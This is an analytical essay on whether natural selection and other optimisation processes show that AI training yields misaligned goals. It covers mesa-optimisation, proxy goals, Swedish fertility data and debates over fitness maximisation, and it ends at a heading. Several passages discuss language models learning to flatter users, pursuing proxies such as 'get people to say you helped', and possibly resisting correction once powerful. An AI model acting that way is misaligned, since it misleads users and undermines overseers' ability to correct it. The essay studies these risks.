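# What evolution, breeding, markets and culture can tell us about the outcomes of AI training

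## The argument from other optimisation processes, and the terms it needs

People who forecast how advanced AI systems will behave often argue from processes outside computing. In the most common version of the argument, natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, yet their descendants use contraception, so an AI system trained to do X may not have X as a goal. Other versions draw on the breeding of dogs and cattle, competition between firms, the spread of customs, or what a child learns while growing up. All of these are optimisation processes in a broad sense, because each repeatedly changes something so that it scores higher on some measure, with or without a designer. That measure is the objective of the process, and whatever the process leaves behind (an organism, a breed, a firm, a custom, a trained model) is its product.

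Forecasters argue from other optimisation processes because they cannot tell how an AI will turn out by inspecting it. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, engineers understand how those numbers produce behaviour less well than anyone understands how a person's DNA does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, expect superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everybody. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies on the comparison with evolution. A critical LessWrong forum post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, treats that comparison as their main argument against current ways of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares used food as an example. A liking for sweet and fatty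 things once led people to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos. The gap between what people pursued and what was good for them was small until technology gave them new options.

The argument is old and still spreading. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist complains of having heard it for fifteen years. Students now meet it alongside the equations of machine learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of undergraduate lecture notes, gives humans as the famous example of a product whose goals diverged from its objective, and cites contraception and the taste for sweet food as evidence. Repeating the argument does not add to the evidence for it.

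### What selection and training do

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose a wood has 99 green beetles for every brown one. Birds spot the green ones more easily, so brown beetles leave on average 10% more surviving young, and the young have their parents' colour. The ratio of brown to green then grows by 10% each generation, even though no beetle is trying to be brown and nothing keeps track of the numbers. After 50 generations slightly more than half of the beetles are brown, and after 100 generations more than 99% are.

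Biologists often state the measure as inclusive genetic fitness: an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, counting its own offspring and also its help to relatives, weighted by relatedness. By that reckoning, two extra nieces whom a woman helps her full sister to raise count for as much as one extra daughter of her own. (Whether this is the right measure to hold humans to is a matter of dispute.)

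Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, works on a single model rather than a population. A neural network is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is bad. A program then computes how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Hanada compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a short way, stopping it, and letting it roll again. In symbols, θ becomes θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where θ is a parameter, J is the loss, and ε is a small number that sets the step size.

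Suppose the network has one parameter, θ, and predicts the price of a bag of apples as θ times its weight in kilos. The only training example is a 2-kilo bag that cost £6. With θ = 1, the prediction is £2, the error is 4, and the loss (half the squared error, a common choice) is 8. The slope is −8, so with ε = 0.1 the parameter rises to 1.8 and the loss drops to 2.88. Another step takes θ to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. The parameter is approaching 3, the price per kilo. The basic step is the same for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text.

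Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward, a number that training raises. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to answer a question with a proof or a joke, and the reward is 1 for a proof and 0 for a joke. In the simplest method, the training program computes the change to the parameters that would make the chatbot's answer more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. Each proof therefore makes proofs more probable, while a joke leaves the parameters unchanged. After many rounds, the chatbot nearly always gives proofs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, the reward comes from a second model that engineers have trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

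In this arithmetic, reward is a multiplier on a change to the parameters. It is a separate question whether the chatbot comes to want reward, proofs, something else or nothing at all, and most of the dispute over the comparison with evolution is about how to answer it.

### One search inside another

The vocabulary for that question comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call something an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for a way to do so; its designer did. Good results therefore don't prove that a product has a goal, and one has to know how it works inside to tell.

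Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through settings of the network's parameters. The network it finds may be a set of fixed responses, or it may itself run a search, for instance by predicting the results of various plans and picking one. If the network does run a search, Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimiser and the network the mesa-optimiser. Each has its own objective. Engineers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores during training.

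"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to walk through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every maze, and training scores can't distinguish an agent with one goal from an agent with the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first agent would go to a door and the second to a red object.

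Redness here is a proxy, meaning something that was correlated with the objective during training and that the product comes to pursue for its own sake. A proxy can be a cause of the objective or an effect of it. Suppose the objective is clean floors. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors will clean them, because sweeping causes cleanliness, until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot whose goal is to have dust in its vacuum bag will also clean floors, because they are the easiest source of dust, until it finds a potted plant and can fill the bag with soil instead.

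Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system pursues a goal other than the objective it was trained on. It differs from the older worry that engineers will pick the wrong objective. Hanada illustrates the older worry with a hypothetical robot that earns reward whenever it detects no rubbish, so it breaks its own camera. The robot is doing what its reward favours, whereas the red-seeking agent learned a different goal even though its reward was good.

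In biology, natural selection is the outer process, and brains, which plan, are among its products. Plants, on this picture, mostly run responses that selection has fixed in advance. Natural selection has no engineer whose intentions it could fail to capture, so any gap between people's goals and fitness must be of the inner kind.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of why training might find a product that searches. Suppose the product will face N situations, each needing its own policy, and the outer process has a total effort P. It can use all of P to tune responses, or it can use an amount f(x) to build a product that applies search effort x to whatever situation it meets. With the second strategy, each situation gets (P − f(x))/N + x. As an invented example, let P be 1,000 and suppose a search ability of x = 20 takes 200 to build. With 10 situations the two strategies tie, at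 100 each. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives each situation 1 and the searching product gives it 20.8. In this model, varied environments therefore favour products that search. The paper acknowledges that the model makes questionable assumptions, and in 2019 its argument was almost wholly theoretical. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022, later revised) cites more recent evidence. In work from 2023, von Oswald and colleagues analysed small-scale computations in transformers, the networks behind language models, and found a simple internal optimisation algorithm with an objective of its own. This is an example of search inside a trained network, though it is far from a machine with plans for the world.

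### Possible, typical, or the same mechanism

A comparison with evolution can support claims of very different strength, and people who disagree about it are often arguing about different claims.

The weakest claim is that an outcome is possible. One sound case is enough to show this, provided that the process actually had the objective in question and its product has a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only to support this claim. They call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. The claim is useful because it rules out the idea that a system must come to want whatever its training rewarded. But hardly anyone holds that idea, and in *The Standard Analogy* the optimist agrees with the pessimist that it is dumb.

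Machine learning now has examples too. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agent still collected keys competently, though most were now useless. Human evolution, unlike this experiment, produced a general intelligence. The pessimist in the dialogue keeps returning to evolution because, he says, it is the only known case of an outer search doing so.

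A much stronger claim is that the outcome is typical, so we should expect misaligned goals by default. "You don't get what you train for" sounds like a claim of this sort. Supporting a claim about frequency requires many cases from a suitable reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. Whoever chooses the cases must do so without looking at how they turned out, and must apply the same test of failure to all of them. One species is not enough to establish a frequency. The usual exchange of examples doesn't establish one either, because each side

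picks its cases for their outcomes. One side brings up loyal dogs, and the other brings up hens that became bullies when breeders selected them for laying.

A claim about mechanism holds that a particular chain of causes produced the outcome in evolution and will also operate in AI training. Supporting such a claim takes fewer cases but much more knowledge of how both processes work. For example, Hubinger and colleagues propose that evolution favoured proxy goals, such as avoiding pain, because they save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids stubbing its toe. A neural network also has limited computation for each answer, so this part of the chain is plausibly present in AI training.

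Their other ingredient applies less well to language models. Early humans could observe nothing about DNA, so the genome would have had to encode a lengthy model of genes to give them the goal of spreading their genes. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on extensive descriptions of how people train language models. Ngo and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from that, because a system can understand what its makers wanted without adopting it as a goal. Gradient descent determines the system's goals, they argue, and it selects for low loss. They are right that understanding is not enough, but evolution cannot be the evidence for what happens when an optimisation process produces something that understands its objective, because for nearly all of human history evolution had produced no such thing.

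The best test of a mechanism is to change the suspected cause and see whether the outcome changes. In the maze, this means painting half of the training doors blue. Ngo and colleagues expect that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many such accidental correlations but leave others, such as the usefulness of acquiring resources, which helps with many tasks. Experimenters can test predictions like these directly on AI systems. Once they have, the case no longer depends on the comparison with evolution, which supplied the hypotheses.

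Two things need settling before the outcome of any process counts for or against AI training. The first is what the process's objective was. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges evolution by how well the species has done, and by that measure human intelligence is a great success. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* suggests that if fitness just means whatever got selected for, then selection optimised humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and people's motives match that list fairly well. Everyone in this dispute accepts that people use contraception, but they disagree about which objective it fails to meet.

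The other question is which features of the process caused the outcome. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes the use of humans' rapid rise as evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalise widely while its good behaviour does not. He attributes that rise to culture, which began to save some of what brains learn. Brains learn enormously faster than genomes change, but nearly everything a brain has learned is lost when it dies. AI training does not delete its learner every generation, so on his account the human precedent gives no reason to expect the same jump. *The evolution argument sucks* argues that a better comparison is learning inside a single brain, where experience adjusts a network step by step much as training does, and draws a less gloomy conclusion from it.

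## Human evolution and the goals people ended up with

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic reading of human evolution in 2007, in an essay called *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection spreads a gene only because the gene leaves more copies than its rivals, he wrote, yet it produced brains that care about sugar, sex, status, music and their own children. Soares defended the same view in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a 2022 forum post that he signed So8res. In 2025 the two men used the argument again in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answer objections to it in the book's online supplement. Put together, the argument runs like this:

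1. Natural selection kept genes by a single measure, the number of copies they left.
2. People do not pursue that measure. They pursue food, sex, status, friendship and family, which went along with it in the past.
3. This happened because a drive for something that goes along with the objective is easier to produce than an understanding of the objective. The drive also comes first, and it stays when understanding arrives.
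4. Once people had more intelligence and better technology, they found ways to satisfy their drives that did nothing for their genes.
5. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever scores well, so it too will produce drives for things that only went along with the objective.
6. An AI with far more power than it had in training will therefore satisfy its drives in ways that do nothing for people, and people will probably die as a side effect.

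Few people dispute that humans trade reproduction off against other things. Soares hoped that this was uncontroversial and thought the inference to AI was what needed defending. Some critics reject the starting point, however, because they doubt that gene copies are the right measure. The inference depends mostly on why people's drives differ from that measure, because if the cause is peculiar to animals, nothing follows about AI.

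### Why squirrels hoard nuts

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain the cause. Food is scarce in winter, and many ancestors of today's squirrels starved before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts were slightly more likely to survive. Over many generations the urge became a compulsion that squirrels have from birth. A squirrel doesn't need to know that hoarding spreads its genes, or even that it will be hungry in January.

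One can imagine a squirrel that wants only to have descendants and stores nuts as part of a plan to have them. It would have to understand that winter is coming, that there will be little food, that animals which don't eat die, and that dead animals don't mate. Human brains can manage all this, but squirrels had to get through winters long before any of them could have had such a brain. The urge to hide nuts could also evolve more easily, because even a weak urge saves a few squirrels. Understanding that winter is coming doesn't save any if they don't also understand starvation.

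Beavers provide an example of a drive of this sort. According to studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. Squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them. If squirrels hid nuts in order to eat them later, they would presumably choose places they could remember.

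The human taste for sugar has a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand food, and they already had a reward system that made some experiences pleasant. Genes that linked the taste of sugar to that system were enough to make them eat ripe fruit. To make them want nutrition itself, genes would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of which foods are healthy, and a link from that knowledge to appetite. The simpler arrangement worked nearly as well in the ancestral environment, because sweet food was usually nutritious and well-fed people had more children.

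In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes an animal that eats an apple in autumn, stores the sugar as fat, survives the winter on it, mates in spring and has young the next summer. A brain that can't think nine months ahead can't connect the apple with the young, but it can learn which tree the apples are on if eating one feels good straight away. So natural selection produced rewards for results that come soon after an action and tend, much later, to lead to offspring.

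Then some hominids became able to plan. Yudkowsky says that a human engineer who had just built a planner would throw out the old rewards and give it one goal, reproduction. The planner would remember past lessons as facts, such as "fatty food usually helps", and would stop eating fatty food if it stopped helping. Natural selection can't redesign a creature this way, because it works by small changes to what already exists. It was much simpler for planning to serve the old rewards, so people began to make clever plans for getting food and sex.

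Knowing why a drive evolved does not switch it off. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's writing, a man and a woman go to a hotel together. He likes her clear complexion, a cue to fertility, and she likes his confident smile, a cue to the status that once meant resources for children. She plans to use birth control, but this doesn't affect the attraction. Knowledge can compete with a drive, as when people diet, but they mostly diet to be healthy or good-looking, which are other things they want for themselves.

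Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, because it strengthens whichever mechanisms improve the score soonest. They give the example of language models, which were often reinforced for flattering users during training and seem to have acquired a basic impulse to do so. A system that wanted its users' lives to go well would praise them only when praise helped. They add that even a pure planner would be a problem, because "help people" and "get people to say you helped" fit the training data equally well. This is the same problem as in the maze with the red doors, and the argument would hold even if every animal perfectly maximised its own fitness.

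### Bear fat and ice cream

The book also claims that even someone who knew exactly how an AI was trained could not predict what it would want. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who have studied human evolution and know that our ancestors needed fat, sugar and salt. They would predict that we'd love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not think of ice cream. The forum post *And it was surprisingly good* describes trying the bear fat dish and liking it.

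So the aliens would have been right about the kind of food people like, and wrong only about which food of that kind they would choose. That failure is much too small to support the argument. An engineer who could predict an AI's goals that accurately would know a good deal. Sucralose, another of the book's examples reported by AI Frontiers, supports the argument better. It tastes sweet but contains no energy, so someone who predicted that people would seek out energy-rich food would wrongly expect them not to want it. The peacock's tail, which AI Frontiers also reports, shows that evolution can have strange results, but it isn't a case of a product departing from the objective. A tail that attracts mates can make a peacock less safe and still leave him with more chicks.

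### What people do when they could have more descendants

If people cared above all about spreading their genes, we would expect them to pay sperm and egg banks to take their donations. In *A lot of people want kids*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the banks pay the donors instead. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for the chance to donate, and most tyrants did not even try to use their power to have thousands of children.

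The sperm-bank example is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Martin Randall, commenting under So8res's post, reported that the banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, that customers pass over many of the accepted donors, and that the rules on abstinence make it harder to find a partner. He still counted the example as evidence. In the same discussion, Ben Pace suggested that a woman could have doctors remove her eggs and get other women to carry them. He guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few could have tens of thousands. Shoshannah Tekofsky answered that society would punish any woman who tried it, and might shun her children. Fear of such punishment would explain why nobody has ten thousand children, but it hardly explains why so few people have six children when they could afford to.

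Yudkowsky and Soares also use a thought experiment to distinguish caring about children from caring about genes. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with different machinery, making the child immune to every illness without changing its personality. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, though in terms of natural selection the treatment would be equivalent to sterility. They are probably right about the parents, but nobody has faced this choice, and birth records are better evidence than guesses about it.

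Women in Sweden had four to five children on average until the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Then the number fell, as it did in other countries that grew richer. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and by 2012 more than half of the world's people lived in populations below that rate. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, a research review, notes that behavioural ecologists have tended to assume that people in such societies are unlikely to be maximising their fitness, partly because so many have no children.

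Low birth rates alone don't prove this. Parents with fewer children can give each of them more food, schooling and money, and if those children then have larger families, the parents could eventually have more descendants. Something like this happened in poorer times. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and reported a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did. Researchers would have to count grandchildren and great-grandchildren to find out whether smaller families lead to more descendants today.

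Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, did the counting. They took 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and used Swedish registers to find all their biological descendants up to the end of 2009. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average and the cohort itself had 1.7. (These two figures are not quite comparable, since nobody can be the parent of a cohort member without having a child. Cohort members who had any children had 2.3.)

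By 2009 some lineages had reached later generations than others, so simply counting descendants would have been misleading. Goodman and colleagues instead estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplied that by their relatedness to the cohort member, and added up the results. In an invented example, a woman born in 1920 has two children who are past childbearing, three grandchildren who can each expect 0.5 more children, and four great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Relatedness is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild, so her score is 0 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 + 4 × 1.8 × 0.125, or about 1.3.

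People's fitness scores rose in a straight line with their number of children, with a correlation of 0.84 and no sign of levelling off even among the largest families. If small families paid off in the long run, the scores would have been highest among people with a middling number of children. The number of children that would have maximised fitness was therefore far above the number that people had.

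Small families did have another advantage. Cohort members who grew up among seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families with one or two, and they were less likely to go to university. Some of this advantage was still visible among the original parents' great-grandchildren. In the discussion under So8res's post, Rob Bensinger had asked whether parents who want many descendants would be tempted to raise poor children with few options if poor people turned out to have larger families. The Swedish parents faced a mild version of that choice, and their behaviour favoured their children's prospects over the number of descendants.

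Goodman and colleagues connect this with a theory of the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. On his account, people evolved to strive for wealth and status because, until recently, these reliably led to more surviving children. People now limit their families to pursue both, even though nearly every child survives. In AI safety terms, status is a proxy, and this is a better documented example than ice cream. The study covers only one generation in one part of a rich country, includes no genetic data, and counts only direct descendants, so it misses help given to nieces and nephews. It also doesn't show what the parents were thinking. Still, the Uppsala results contradict a clear prediction of the theory that modern people limit their families to leave more descendants in the long run.

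### Counting grandchildren

The most popular objection to the argument starts from a point Yudkowsky himself made in 2007, that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness. Pope developed the objection in a comment under So8res's post. He argued that genes influence values only indirectly, by shaping how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and that a person's values then form during life from the concepts that person has. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not come to value it, and natural selection could not favour brains that readily did. Pope compares instilling that value through genes to getting an aeroplane to a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of its fuselage before take-off and don't know where the airport is.

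An AI system will presumably have a concept of human values before its training ends. If Pope is right, humans would have ended up indifferent to genetic fitness even if it were easy to give AI systems the goals their makers intended. The human case would then be no evidence about how easy this is.

The usual reply is that our ancestors didn't need genetics to count grandchildren or tell a large family from a small one. James Payor, answering Pope, thought that they did have some sense of the multitude of their descendants and the power of their family. The goal "have as many surviving grandchildren as possible" would promote fitness better than a mixture of hunger, lust and vanity, and it would have been available for many thousands of years. Yet most people's plans for the week have nothing to do with grandchildren, and most would find the thought of having a hundred more tiring than attractive.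 Apparently natural selection did not make this anyone's overriding goal, even though people had a usable concept of it.

Pope's answer was that people do value family and descendants more than genetic fitness, as his account predicts. He added that differences in fitness show up too late for a brain to learn from them. A reward that arrives thirty years after an act will not reinforce it. This is a good explanation, but it differs from the original objection. It implies that fitness was too remote a goal, and that having a concept of it would not have been enough.

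Remoteness is much less of a problem for AI companies, which can score an answer seconds after a chatbot gives it. Two other possible causes do apply to AI training. One is the saving in computation that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The other is that natural selection had to adapt machinery that was already there. Payor argued that gradient descent has to do much the same, because it has no separate module of values to adjust, only a mass of parameters in which any small change that improves the score can be made. As possible evidence, he mentioned that it seems hard to retrain a finished language model to fill in a gap in the middle of a text, but easy to train one to do so from the start.

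The reply about grandchildren also takes for granted that a stronger desire for grandchildren would have given our ancestors more of them. Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence that people in traditional societies had close to the best number of births for fitness, given how much each extra child took from the others, though they also cite work that disputes this. If hunger, lust and vanity already led people to have close to the best number, a direct desire for grandchildren would have added little. Its absence would then be only weak evidence that natural selection could not have produced it.

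The objection therefore succeeds against the simplest version of the argument, in which evolution's failure to make people want fitness shows that training will fail to make AI want what we want. It does not affect the warning from Ngo and colleagues that a system can understand a goal without adopting it, but that warning is not based on human evolution.

### A few generations of contraception

If people's drives served their genes well until recently, the only problem may be that the world changed too fast, as Tekofsky argued in a comment on So8res's post. She said the desire for sex was an excellent proxy for having children until birth control spoiled it. But birth control also means that the people who leave descendants will increasingly be those who want children for their own sake. She wrote that evolution is still training us, and that the last hundred years are a very short time.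 She also knew people who already made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind.

The arithmetic supports her about the timing. Suppose that 1% of people have a heritable wish for large families, and that it gives them the same 10% advantage as the brown beetles. Swedish fertility began to fall about five generations before Goodman and colleagues stopped counting. In five generations the 1% would become 1.6%. Reaching half the population would take about fifty generations, as it did for the beetles, which for people is well over a thousand years. So we can't infer from people's continued use of contraception what natural selection would eventually do about it. Yudkowsky himself allowed, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, that a billion more years of natural selection might produce true fitness maximisers.

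A forum user called tailcalled agreed with Tekofsky about the distant future but replied that people today are mostly not maximisers. Thomas Kwa gave a more important reply. He argued that the comparison with humans interests AI researchers because they want to know what happens when a system that behaved well while it was weak becomes stronger than its trainers, and that a fast change of environment is the right test of this. Later selection may well repair the human mismatch, but an AI might not undergo any more selection after things go wrong. Soares made the same point on the Clearer Thinking podcast when he said, in a remark about Oreos, that the gap was small until technology widened it.

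Kwa's reply is sound if the change happens only once and nobody can correct the system afterwards. AI companies normally can make corrections. They retrain their models every few months and, unlike natural selection, they deliberately look for faults. If AI systems gain power gradually, their makers will see many small mismatches and can train against each one. Pessimists answer that the last step is different from the earlier ones. A general who is loyal with one battalion may not be loyal with the whole army, and a test that pretends to give an AI that much power works only if the AI believes the power is real. Whether the recency of contraception should reassure anyone therefore depends on how suddenly AI systems gain power and whether they would let people correct them, which are not facts about human evolution.

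Not every small difference in goals necessarily grows with power. TurnTrout, another commenter on So8res's post, imagined an exact copy of himself who also valued coffee, at about $40 a month. He doubted that the two would be badly at odds if one of them became very powerful. The copy would want everything he wanted, plus some coffee. Contraception is different because it lets people have the sex they want without the reproduction that mattered for their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an AI which cared about friendliness only as much as people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent the equivalent of birth control for friendliness. That prediction is plausible if the AI wants something that merely resembles friendliness and is easier to get without people. If it wants friendliness itself and a few other things, it is more like TurnTrout's coffee-drinking copy.

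## How the verdict on evolution depends on the objective assumed

Goodman and colleagues scored each person in Uppsala by their number of descendants, weighted by relatedness, and people who stopped at two children scored badly. A low score is a poor reason to fault them if natural selection was never selecting for that score. Biologists disagree about what natural selection maximises, if anything. Ecologists usually assume that it maximises fitness. According to Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, most population geneticists, who study how genes spread, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption.

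### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964, along with a rule for when natural selection makes a social trait more common. The trait spreads if and only if

rb − c > 0

Here c is the number of offspring an animal loses by helping another, and b is the number of extra offspring the other animal has as a result. The r is relatedness, a measure of genetic similarity. It is 1 for the animal itself, a half for a full sibling, a quarter for a half-sibling and 0 for a random member of the population. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more. Then rb − c is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and the habit spreads. If birds did the same for half-sisters, rb − c would be 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, and the habit would die out.

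Hamilton's measure of an animal's inclusive fitness counts the help it gives but not the help it receives. Otherwise the same chick could count twice, once for its mother and once for the aunt who helped raise it. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) warns that the mistake of counting both is tempting with species in which young adults help at the nest and later get helpers of their own. Crediting a bird with both kinds of help exaggerates the advantage of helping.

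The most general version of Hamilton's rule is always true because it assumes very little. Its r, b and c are statistics that a researcher calculates from full data on the population, and anyone with those data could work out directly whether the trait is spreading. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares it to the statement that a candidate becomes US president if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. He still finds the rule useful for sorting explanations. For instance, if a trait reduces the number of offspring its owner has and spreads anyway, either relatives benefit or something other than natural selection is spreading it.

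### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

George Price published a still more general equation in 1970:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

The letter z stands for any measurable character, such as height, and z̄ is its population average. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An individual has w offspring, and w̄ is the average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if individuals with more of the character tend to have more offspring. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring, and E means the average over all parents. *Price's equation made clear* identifies the covariance with selection and the other term with transmission, meaning any systematic difference between parents and offspring.

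Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* retells a biology textbook example that shows how the equation works. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, so they leave more offspring than the remaining bushes. But trunks take energy, and once all the plants have them, they shade each other and bear less fruit than they did as bushes. With invented numbers, suppose a bush leaves 3 − 2p offspring and a tree leaves 4 − 2p, where p is the share of plants that are trees. A tree then always leaves one more offspring than a bush.

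When half the plants are trees, a bush leaves 2 offspring, a tree leaves 3, and w̄ is 2.5. Let z be 1 for a tree and 0 for a bush. The covariance is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If all young plants resemble their parents, the transmission term is zero, and the share of trees rises by 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. If a tenth of the trees' seeds grew into bushes, the transmission term would be 0.5 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.15, and the share would rise by only (0.25 − 0.15)/2.5 = 0.04, from 50% to 54%.

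The equation follows from definitions, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it shows which quantities matter. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* spells out that dividing by w̄ removes any change in the size of the population. If every plant had twice as many offspring, trees would gain on bushes just as fast as before. In the example, the average number of offspring is 3 − p, so natural selection alone reduces it from 3 to 2 as trees take over.

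This seems to contradict a famous theorem. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher wrote that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so many readers concluded that natural selection never lowers average fitness. But Fisher himself later constructed a case in which it does. In 1972 Price proposed a reading on which both are correct. The theorem concerns only the change that would occur if each gene kept its present average effect on fitness while the genes themselves became more or less common. For separate generations, it is

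partial change in w̄ = σ²/w̄

where σ² is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the average effects of single genes. In the half-and-half population, σ² is 0.25, so the partial change is 0.1. One can check this by giving the new mixture the old fitnesses: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, up from 2.5. The actual average in the next generation is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The theorem holds, and the plants are leaving fewer offspring.

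The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested that the partial change is what natural selection would cause in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch objects that natural selection can't act in a constant environment of this kind, because by acting it changes which genes are common. For example, when natural selection produces more trees, it also produces more shade. He seems right, and if so, Fisher's theorem doesn't support the idea that natural selection pushes a population towards higher average fitness. The idea does hold in some simple models, such as those with one relevant gene, random mating, and fitnesses that don't depend on how common each type is.

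### Organisms as maximisers

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, defends a claim about individuals rather than averages. Once every plant in the example is a tree, each leaves 2 offspring, and a lone bush among them would leave 1. So each tree is doing as well as it can given what the others do, even though the population is at its least fertile. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends understanding maximisation in roughly this way, by asking whether a rare mutant could do better than the usual type.

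In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen (1999) set out to connect the mathematics of gene frequencies with the mathematics economists use for a person choosing the best option. Grafen (2002) proved the first such links. Under certain assumptions, including no mutation, every individual has the best of the available forms if and only if there are no differences in fitness and no available form would spread if it appeared. Grafen (2006) extended the proof to animals that affect each other's reproduction, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise.

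Birch replies that such a population need not stay as it is. Suppose the best form needs one copy each of two versions of a gene, A and B, and every individual has AB. All of them are optimal, but if they mate at random, half their young will not be, because a quarter will have AA and a quarter BB. Sickle-cell anaemia is a real example. One copy of the gene protects against malaria and two copies cause the anaemia, so natural selection keeps the gene in the population and some children are ill in every generation. Grafen has drawn attention to these cases himself, but he regards them as exceptions. Birch thinks we can learn how exceptional they are only from evidence about real populations. Mutations may overcome such obstacles given enough time in a stable environment, but no theorem guarantees that a population will have either.

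Okasha and Grafen have also disagreed about which quantity an animal would be maximising. If two hunters catch more than twice as much as one, it is unclear how much of the extra each should get credit for, so inclusive fitness is hard to define. Okasha and Johannes Martens, among others, suggested using the average number of offspring instead, which predicts the spread of genes in more models. Levin and Grafen reply in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) that this number depends partly on what an animal's partners do, which the animal can't adjust. They accept Birch's 2017 compromise that the assumptions behind inclusive fitness are rarely exactly true, but are nearly true when each gene has only a small effect, and that most complex adaptations may arise from such genes. Wild and West also call maximisation a very useful approximation.

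When ecologists say that a bird maximises inclusive fitness, they mean that it behaves as if it wanted to, in conditions like those in which its habits evolved. Neither side thinks that animals actually want inclusive fitness. A couple in Stockholm who use contraception live in different conditions, so they are not a counterexample to Grafen. The pessimistic argument about AI also depends on a much weaker claim than the one Grafen was trying to prove. It requires only that natural selection kept variants according to a measure of this kind, which it did. A process can do this without ever maximising the measure. Trees replace bushes because they leave more offspring, whether or not the average number of offspring rises.

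### Selecting for fitness or for traits

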